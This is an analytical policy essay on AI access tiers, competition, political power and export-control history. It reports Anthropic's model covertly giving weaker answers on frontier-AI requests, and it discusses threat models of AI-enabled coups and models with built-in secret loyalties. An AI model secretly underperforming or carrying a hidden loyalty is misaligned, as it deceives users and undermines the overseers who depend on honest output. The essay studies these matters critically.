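The sharpest dispute about competition concerned a safeguard against building rival AI models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would give deliberately weaker answers, without users knowing, to some requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to design AI chips or set up large training runs. In the original wording quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it might alter the prompt or steer the model internally, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

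According to the original text, Fable's safeguard against distillation (copying a model by training on its answers) was visible from the start, and only the one for frontier AI development was hidden. Some later accounts, including the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), instead describe the hidden safeguard as one against distillation.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Anthropic had confidentially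 filed to go public just over a week earlier.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June and had announced the details of a change by the next day. The restriction would remain, but users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

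Anthropic defends the restriction on safety grounds, arguing that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that the motive might be partly competitive but still considered the restriction legitimate. Anthropic's own findings somewhat weaken the safety argument. The company judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research and found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own progress. A smaller boost to competitors could still matter, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how serious the risk was.

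### When does a misuse rule also limit competition?

One useful test is whether a careful competitor can get an exemption. Anthropic's cybersecurity restrictions pass this test, since Anthropic gave Mythos to Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, at the launch of Glasswing. The restriction on frontier AI development does worse. Anthropic's stated worry is about developers without adequate safeguards, but its explanation of the rule mentions no exemption for developers whose safeguards are as good as its own. Anthropic's terms also ban customers from using Claude to build competing models, however safe, and its technical documentation calls the original hidden measures "competitive use safeguards".

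Rules against distillation help limit misuse and protect the developer's commercial advantage. A model distilled from Claude may have its dangerous skills without its classifiers, but a company that copies only Claude's writing style gains a cheaper product and little ability to do harm. The safety argument for these rules is therefore strong for answers about exploits or viruses and weak for most others.

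### Facebook's favoured apps

Facebook's treatment of app developers is a well-documented example of a protective rule with private exceptions. In 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, and it completed the change in 2015. The danger was real because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of people through an app that only a small fraction of them had used.

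In December 2018 a UK parliamentary committee published internal Facebook emails it had seized from Six4Three, an app developer that was suing Facebook. The committee concluded that certain companies had kept full access to data on users' friends after Facebook restricted that access for others. PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users' data* named Airbnb and Netflix among the companies with preferential access. In an email quoted by VentureBeat's *Internal documents imply Facebook whitelisted apps for more data access* (2018), a Facebook director wrote that the company had approved the dating services Badoo, Hot or Not and Bumble for a special tool.

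The emails also suggest a commercial motive. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, wrote that the idea of tying access to how much a developer was worth financially to Facebook kept recurring in the documents (*Facebook accused of giving access to users' data*, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a colleague that without limits on access he saw few ways to "get developers to pay us at all" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). In its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), Facebook said that the leak was selective, that it had never sold people's data, and that a list of friends was different from the friends' own data.

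In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported part of this account in a complaint alleging that dozens of approved developers had kept access to friends' data after the cut-off, some until 2018. Facebook settled the case, which also covered other privacy allegations, for $5 billion. In 2020 the FTC brought a competition case against Facebook, partly over its refusal to give competing apps access to its platform. Judge James Boasberg ruled in 2021 that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful, and that the specific refusals, from 2013, were too old to support an injunction. In November 2025 he ruled against the FTC on the rest of the case because it had not proved that the company still had a monopoly.

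The emails are good evidence that Facebook made exceptions and that its executives discussed access in terms of money. They do not show how much business the excluded apps lost. Outsiders learned the details only because of a lawsuit, years after Facebook made the decisions.

### What competition law can do

US law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers, and no AI developer is clearly a monopolist. According to Besanson, Anthropic had 32% of the market for business access to language models in April, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A regulator could define a narrower market, such as models that can write advanced exploits, in which Anthropic briefly had almost no competition. But the FTC's case against Facebook took nearly five years to reach a judgment, far longer than any lead has lasted so far.

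European law is more open to such complaints. In a February 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company may break the law by refusing to connect a competitor's app to a platform it has opened to others. The court accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. An AI developer would probably use the same defence, and a court would have to decide whether the danger was real.

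*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an earlier legal essay with the same title as Besanson's paper, expects developers that exclude competitors to do so largely through service quality and access terms. Comparing prices would therefore miss much of the problem. The essay also describes a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which a company offers generous access until others depend on it, then tightens the terms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that having many apps to choose from does not guarantee competition if they all rely on the same model. The EU's Digital Markets Act can impose duties on large platforms before any harm occurs, which suits a fast-moving market better than a lawsuit does.

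### Why the advantage may not last

The group with privileged access has grown from a few dozen organisations to include individual bug hunters, and Mythos now has rivals from OpenAI and Moonshot, the latter with open weights. Besanson's basic model has only one AI developer, so it cannot represent this kind of competition.

Costs are also falling. In the UK government's hardest network test, a run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half as much as one with GPT-6 Astra. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charged no more for Mythos 5.

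Investors seem to think new competitors can threaten established companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found strong market reactions to the Chinese model R1 in January 2025 and to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, but other news during both periods makes the cause uncertain.

But a lead that expires for one model can begin again with the next. By the time an open-weight model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic had given approved customers two newer versions. A company that always gets new models first could stay ahead of its competitors for years, even if each lead lasts only a few months.

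## Could access tiers concentrate political power?

An AI developer's staff always get its new models first. They form the highest access tier, although it isn't listed in any application programme. The developer can also do things with a model that it lets no customer do, such as switching off every safeguard, retraining the model for a new purpose, or running as many copies as its chips allow.

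Most internal use is probably ordinary programming and testing. But in December 2026, two developers revealed that their unreleased models had provided knowledge that any intelligence service would want.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical and can't be patched like an ordinary bug, so anyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones, such as the US government's post-quantum standards, which are unaffected. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

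They have a good reason for the secrecy. Publishing the method could help attackers against everyone who had not yet switched to new cryptography, and the companies could not have told every defender without also telling attackers. Large organisations are slow to switch. Both companies had expected to need several years, and even after speeding up they will not finish until the first half of 2027. A government is a sensible first contact because it sets standards and can order its own agencies to switch.

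As a result, a few researchers know the methods, some US officials know what the weaknesses are, and everyone else knows only that the weaknesses exist. These officials include staff at the NSA, which both protects American secrets and breaks into foreign networks, and could use an unpublished weakness for either purpose. Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell how long officials knew before they warned the public on 2 December.

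Outsiders cannot judge the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compared two official documents from 2 December. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that it saw no immediate and widespread threat. These statements could both be true if the danger is serious but develops slowly, but independent cryptographers cannot check without knowing which algorithms are involved.

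There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the findings. But for an unknown period, other people's protection depended partly on the honesty of a small group they could not identify. The companies also tightened security around their most capable models. That makes theft harder, but if fewer employees can then see how colleagues use the models, it also makes internal misuse harder to notice.

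### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the political danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and they began with how coups work without AI. Such coups need other people's cooperation, and the argument is that AI would remove that need.

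South Korea shows how much that cooperation can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to overturn the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the quick vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

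The part of the paper that concerns exclusive access can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems become very good at designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning strategy.
2. A few company executives or officials control the best systems, and nobody else has anything comparable.
3. They can put those systems to work without asking staff who might refuse or raise the alarm.
4. The resulting advantage is large enough to overcome the institutions that would normally stop them.

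AI systems could help plotters stage a coup by developing autonomous weapons without human engineers, or by hacking into military robots that a state already uses. An elected leader could use them to find gaps in constitutional safeguards and plan propaganda. Plotters might not need to match the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

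The paper also argues that a head of state could replace soldiers with machines built to obey that one person, and that a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the whole government uses. Access rules would do little about either problem, because the danger comes from how the model is trained and remains even if everyone can use it. Exclusive access, by contrast, could be dangerous even if the model has no secret loyalty and does what its few users ask.

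### How much could AI do in place of people?

The evidence is strongest for hacking. OpenAI's best models broke into the UK government's hardest test network in every completed run. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test. Testers may start with access that a real attacker would lack. Someone who breaks into a ministry's computers can read its files or shut the computers down, but still cannot make its staff follow orders.

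A developer may gain an advantage in persuasion from how it trains a model as well as from how capable the model is. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the techniques that worked best also tended to make models less accurate. A developer can train its model this way and keep it private. But the developer still has to get people to listen, and opponents can use other models to respond.

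Political strategy is the hardest capability to assess, because no benchmark measures whether a model could plan a successful seizure of power. Weapons design is easier to test, but building the weapon still takes factories, materials and usually many workers.

Surveillance is probably the clearest case in which AI could replace people whose cooperation a repressive government once needed. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, besides its many informers, to watch some 16 million people. Much of the staff's work was reading, listening and writing reports, which language models can do. This work requires no new weapon, and a model would not have to be the best in the world to do it.

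### Rival developers and physical force

Competition makes exclusive access hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. Both warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Downloadable models have trailed frontier models in hacking by four to seven months. An executive planning to exploit a lead would have to act within months and assume that competitors had similar tools.

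Davidson and his co-authors reply that the lead could grow once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose one developer automates its research six months before its rival and then progresses five times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability between their models is five times as large. In June, Anthropic said AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its own progress. Two versions of Mythos have come out since, so that finding may be out of date.

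Competition between developers also does little to limit a government that has access to all their models. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). President Trump's June order already lets the government see the most capable models before other trusted partners do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that without shared standards for access, each developer must negotiate with the government alone. A company is poorly placed to refuse the government's demands when officials have just named it a security risk.

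The strongest objection to the idea that an AI company could stage a coup is that companies have no armies. Their models run in data centres that have known addresses and need large amounts of electricity, and police can arrest their executives. A company might get around this by hacking weapons in a country whose forces relied heavily on autonomous machines, but most such machines still need people to fuel, arm and repair them.

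The objection is much weaker for a president or a general, who already commands soldiers and mainly needs to reduce the number of people able to refuse orders. An illegal seizure of power using AI therefore seems more likely to come from inside a government, perhaps with a developer's help, than from a company acting alone. Governments' current use of restricted models is relevant evidence, although ordinary intelligence work is very different from a coup.

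### Military and intelligence use of Mythos

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the department moved to cut the company off, and in March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the department were using it too. At the same time, government lawyers were arguing in court that the company's tools endangered national security.

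The NSA reportedly first used Mythos to test its own systems, then to look for flaws in Microsoft's. By June it was exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use the model. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model.

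These accounts rely on anonymous sources. If they are right, Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability while helping one government prepare to hack with it. Supporters could answer that the NSA, unlike a criminal gang, works under laws and congressional oversight. But preparing to hack is not the defensive work that Anthropic said it created Project Glasswing to do.

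The government's spies also got Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants. Axios reported on 21 April that CISA did not have the model. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency received full access around 10 June, before the White House had set clear rules for using the model.

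The June export order then interrupted the NSA's work. Defense One reported that some analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos. An official said the agency's security testers had already lost it because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other agreements. One part of the administration had disrupted another's work, which is some reason to doubt that a government would use exclusive access in a coordinated way.

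### Can a developer refuse its government?

If AI systems take over work that soldiers and analysts do now, some of the power to refuse that work passes to the companies that supply the systems. The dispute over Anthropic's limits has tested whether a company can use that power.

Courts have split over the two designations against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the department to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation.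 Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters elect a president and Congress, not Anthropic's managers, to decide how the armed forces work. A private company that could veto lawful military operations would itself be a concentration of power. But surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the areas where AI could most reduce the number of people who have a chance to refuse an unlawful order. Once the military has a system without limits, nobody may be in a position to object if it is used unlawfully.

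Competition weakens the developer's position. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the department had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". There are innocent reasons to want one, since a safeguard that blocks harmless virology questions would hinder an army doctor. But a government that can switch suppliers can more easily get around a company that objects, even though the same competition makes it harder for any one developer to seize power.

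### What outsiders can find out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover internal use. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

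The public cannot see those summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to outsiders, so its staff can use the model for months before anyone else knows it exists.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also might not cover an executive who used a model to plan an unlawful seizure of power. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to deal with safety incidents, but an engineer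 elsewhere in the company might be the one who notices something wrong.

The EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI contrasts these published legal powers with the classified threshold in Trump's order. But the EU's rules mainly apply to models that a company has put on the European market, so they give the office little insight into a model that only the developer's staff in California use.

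Outsiders learn about military use largely through leaks and lawsuits. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Contracts can show what an agency wanted to buy, but usually not how its staff used it. Members of Congress have had trouble following events too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August some of them attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures.

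### The danger of giving everyone access

Giving many more people the same capabilities would make it harder for any one group to hold power exclusively, but some of those people would want to do harm. Suppose 10,000 people could use a model that designs dangerous pathogens, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of trying to start an epidemic. The chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% a year, compared with about 0.05% if only 50 people could use the model.

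The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, civilisation might survive only with very effective policing and global governance. Those are the powers Davidson and his co-authors would least like a small group to control.

How widely a capability should be available depends mainly on whether one person's use of it protects others from someone else's. For example, two political parties with equally good strategists can counter each other, but being able to make a virus doesn't help someone stop a virus made by another person.

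| Capability | Danger if few people have it | Danger if many people have it | Access that best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pathogens | The holder can threaten everyone else | One attacker could start an epidemic | Very few users, with more than one institution watching |
| Breaking cryptography | The holder can read other people's secrets | Criminals can too, until systems switch | Few users, with an early public warning |
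| Writing exploits | The holder can spy on or disable opponents | Criminals attack systems that nobody has patched | Few at first, then more as patches spread |
| Finding flaws in one's own code | Favoured firms are safer than others | Some people scan stolen code | Many users |
| Political strategy and persuasion | One side can outplan the others | There is more propaganda, but opponents can answer it | Many users, including the opposition |

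The table simplifies some hard cases. Wide access to AI persuasion, for example, could help fraudsters, who have no organised opponents. But the table does show why a single rule for the "most capable" models works badly. A rule strict enough to keep pathogen capabilities from spreading would also limit AI political strategy to a few insiders. Loosening it to give more people access to political strategy would also give more people the means to start an epidemic.

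Developers can partly separate these capabilities for their customers, as Anthropic does with its cybersecurity and biology programmes. Their own staff can still use a single model that has all of them, which is why some researchers propose special checks on internal use. The US government's review is less well suited to the problem because it selects models by their hacking skills, so it would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at political strategy but mediocre at hacking.

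## What do export controls show about restricting technology by country?

The June order against Anthropic sorted people by nationality, a cruder test than the companies' own vetting. The US government has long restricted technology in similar ways. In the 1990s it limited foreign access to powerful computers and strong encryption, and gave civilians everywhere a less accurate satellite navigation signal than its own forces used. Enough time has passed to see roughly what those restrictions delayed and what harm they did. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied country tiers to AI, but the government never enforced it.

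### Powerful computers

The US government controlled exports of fast computers because the same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, describes the four tiers of countries that the Commerce Department created in January 1996.

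| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South Africa, much of Southeast Asia | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost no exports |

At first, the controls limited which computers tier 3 countries could buy. GAO's September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, found that these countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors, so the controls cost the industry less than its complaints suggested.

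But some computers reached the wrong buyers. After the United States refused to approve sales to Russia for nuclear work, Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Getting them moved to a commercial computing centre in the same town took two years of negotiations. China did not let American officials check how buyers were using computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections.

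Buyers could also combine machines that needed no licence. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence threshold for tier 3 countries was 28,000. One research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster from readily available parts. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do much of the scheduling by hand without a manufacturer's software. The controls still caused some inconvenience, but they no longer kept the computing power out of reach.

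Ordinary computers were improving so fast that the government kept raising the threshold.

| Announced | Licence needed for tier 3 above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian), 6,500 (military) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold for civilian buyers doubled about every 15 months. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

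A computer's speed was also a poor measure of its danger. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a supercomputer rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion well requires data from real tests, which few countries have. The study behind the government's decisions concluded that nobody knew enough to say which countries could make good use of a fast computer for a particular military purpose. Nobody can therefore say how long the controls delayed any weapons programme.

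Computer companies had some influence over the thresholds. According to IT World Canada, the GAO found that the government had not properly justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 and had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations. The companies knew the market best but also had the most to gain from a higher limit.

President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computer exports because no meaningful standard was left, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. That law also delayed some increases in the speed limit by six months while Congress reviewed them. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such controls agreed to replace their measure of speed, which had become useless mainly because nobody could stop ordinary computers from improving.

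### Encryption

For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 the government let companies export software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and Canadians and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The government later allowed stronger encryption for some foreign organisations, beginning with banks in 1997.

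Weak keys made foreigners' messages easier for American intelligence agencies to read, but also for anyone else with enough computers. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by Netscape's export encryption in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

The intelligence benefit of the controls is still secret. They probably had the most effect on mass-market products, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. They did less to stop people who looked for stronger encryption. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. In 1997 his company legally exported a newer version by printing the source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned.

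The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) estimated that export controls on encryption cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Foreign companies met some of the demand that American companies could not. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The growth of online commerce, pressure from industry and several lawsuits also made the controls harder to defend. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

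The weak encryption outlasted the rule. Servers had to support the export versions to communicate with foreign browsers, and many operators never turned that support off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited it:

1. An attacker intercepts a browser's first message to a website and changes it to request export-grade encryption.
2. The server, which still supports the old option, sends a weak 512-bit key.
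3. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing power and can then read or alter the traffic.

When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the server for the National Security Agency's website. Two later attacks, Logjam and DROWN, also exploited encryption weakened for export. The export restriction was meant to leave foreigners vulnerable, but it also made Americans vulnerable, even 15 years after the government relaxed it.

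### The degraded GPS signal

From 1990, the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres, while American and allied forces had keys that removed the errors. The tiers separated military from civilian users, so an American fishing boat got the same degraded signal as an Iranian one.

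The degraded signal made it harder for an enemy to guide weapons with a cheap receiver, but it also affected US forces. During the Gulf War, they did not have enough military receivers and used thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon turned the errors off.

Civilians soon found a way around the restriction. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to others nearby. In the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard began providing this service along the American coast, with accuracy of 10 metres or better, while another part of the government was still adding the error deliberately.

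In 1995, a National Research Council committee recommended that the United States stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. President Clinton promised in 1996 to end the practice within a decade, and did so on 1 May 2000. He explained that the military could now deny the signal in a particular region when national security required it, so it no longer had to degrade the signal worldwide.

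Other countries still wanted to replace GPS after Selective Availability ended. The European Union approved the development of Galileo, its own satellite system, in 2002 and had spent about €10 billion on it by 2020. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. The GPS signal had become more accurate, but the Europeans' main complaint was that another government could still switch it off.

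### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration brought back country tiers a week before it left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the new rule as a way to spread American AI to friendly countries while keeping it from adversaries.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Practically unrestricted |
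| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Brazil | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Restricted countries | China and others under a US arms embargo | Tight licensing |

The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the favoured group, although all 27 share a single market. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's limit, which exempted most universities and hospitals.

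Companies could get more chips by becoming verified end users, which meant passing a review of their security and trustworthiness. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes two kinds of this status. A company based in an allied country could apply for universal status, which allowed it to keep up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, but less than 7% in any one non-allied country. A company based in any other unrestricted country could apply for national status, which allowed it to buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

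These percentages favoured the largest companies. An American cloud provider with a million chips could have put almost 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the country's basic allowance of 50,000 for buyers without verified status. A Polish company could have applied for national status, but until it was approved it would have shared that allowance with the country's other unverified buyers.

The rule also placed the first American export restrictions on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally refuse a licence to send the weights outside the allied countries. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, weaker closed models would drop out of the rule without a president having to raise a threshold, which partly solved the problem that had ruined the computer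 controls.

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Chip companies and some of the countries the rule limited had objected to it. The rule therefore provides evidence about how hard it is to keep tiers for AI chips after an election, but not about whether they work.

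### What replaced it

The rule remained law for 18 months without being enforced. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) pointed out in May that the announcement had stopped enforcement but had not repealed the rule. The Commerce Department had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February and withdrawn it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department had also relaxed one of the strictest controls in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case.

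The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the restriction on model weights. China still faces licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. It can extend this requirement to other countries. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

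Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence for those five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. American companies may well be less likely to divert chips to China, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local companies that would not divert chips.

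At the end of the year, the US government had no special export category for the weights of the country's most capable models, although in June it had claimed the power to stop foreigners from using two of them over the internet.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a government can recover a computer. Moving Russia's IBM machines out of a weapons laboratory took two years, while Anthropic cut off every Fable user in one evening. Encryption software was even harder to control than computers because no one could find and delete every copy.

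GPS is a closer comparison because it is also a service that its owner can change at any time. But GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and cannot identify who receives the signal. Selective Availability was crude partly because this left few other choices. An AI developer can log each user's requests, so it can block one user or one kind of request without making the model worse for everyone. This weakens the case for excluding whole countries.

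These advantages apply only to the developer's own copy. Building a supercomputer industry takes factories and years of experience, and in 1998 the GAO still thought Russian, Chinese and Indian machines had limited capabilities. But anyone with a gigabit connection could download a compressed copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in a little over three hours. The United States and Japan could coordinate supercomputer sales in 1984 because they were the two main producers. Today the leading producers of AI models include the United States and China, and the American controls are aimed largely at China.

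*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), which presents an economic model from the research organisation RAND, explains why such controls weaken even when the rules stay the same. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, algorithms and knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. Suppose copying it costs $100 million at first and only 10 organisations would pay that much. If the cost falls to $1 million, perhaps 1,000 would, and the government has to watch a hundred times as many potential buyers. Restrictions on chips or cloud access raise the cost again, but they delay copying only for a limited time.

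Sytsma recommends protecting whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because those things may stay scarce even after the model is widely available. The history of computers supports this advice. A country with a fast computer but no nuclear test data still could not simulate its weapons properly. The advice works less well for hacking, where an attacker may need little beyond the model and a vulnerable target, so the equivalent defense is to fix the target.

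The encryption case also suggests that excluding some countries could make software less secure in others. If programmers in excluded countries write and check their code with weaker tools, some of the flaws they miss will remain in their software for years, and other countries, including the United States, may buy it. Unlike the weaknesses in export-grade encryption, these flaws would be accidental, but they could last just as long.

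### How countries responded in 2026

At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company declined. US officials told the New York Times that the Chinese government had almost certainly directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it knew nothing about the request and denied a government connection. If the officials were right, China valued access to Mythos in April and had no equally good model it could use. Seven months later, Moonshot published the weights of a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5.

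Mistral, the French company developing an alternative to Mythos, could give European banks a supplier outside the reach of the US Commerce Department, even if its model is worse. Not every European official objected to Anthropic's restrictions, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised them. A regulator can reasonably want to limit how many people have a hacking tool and still want its own banks to have it.

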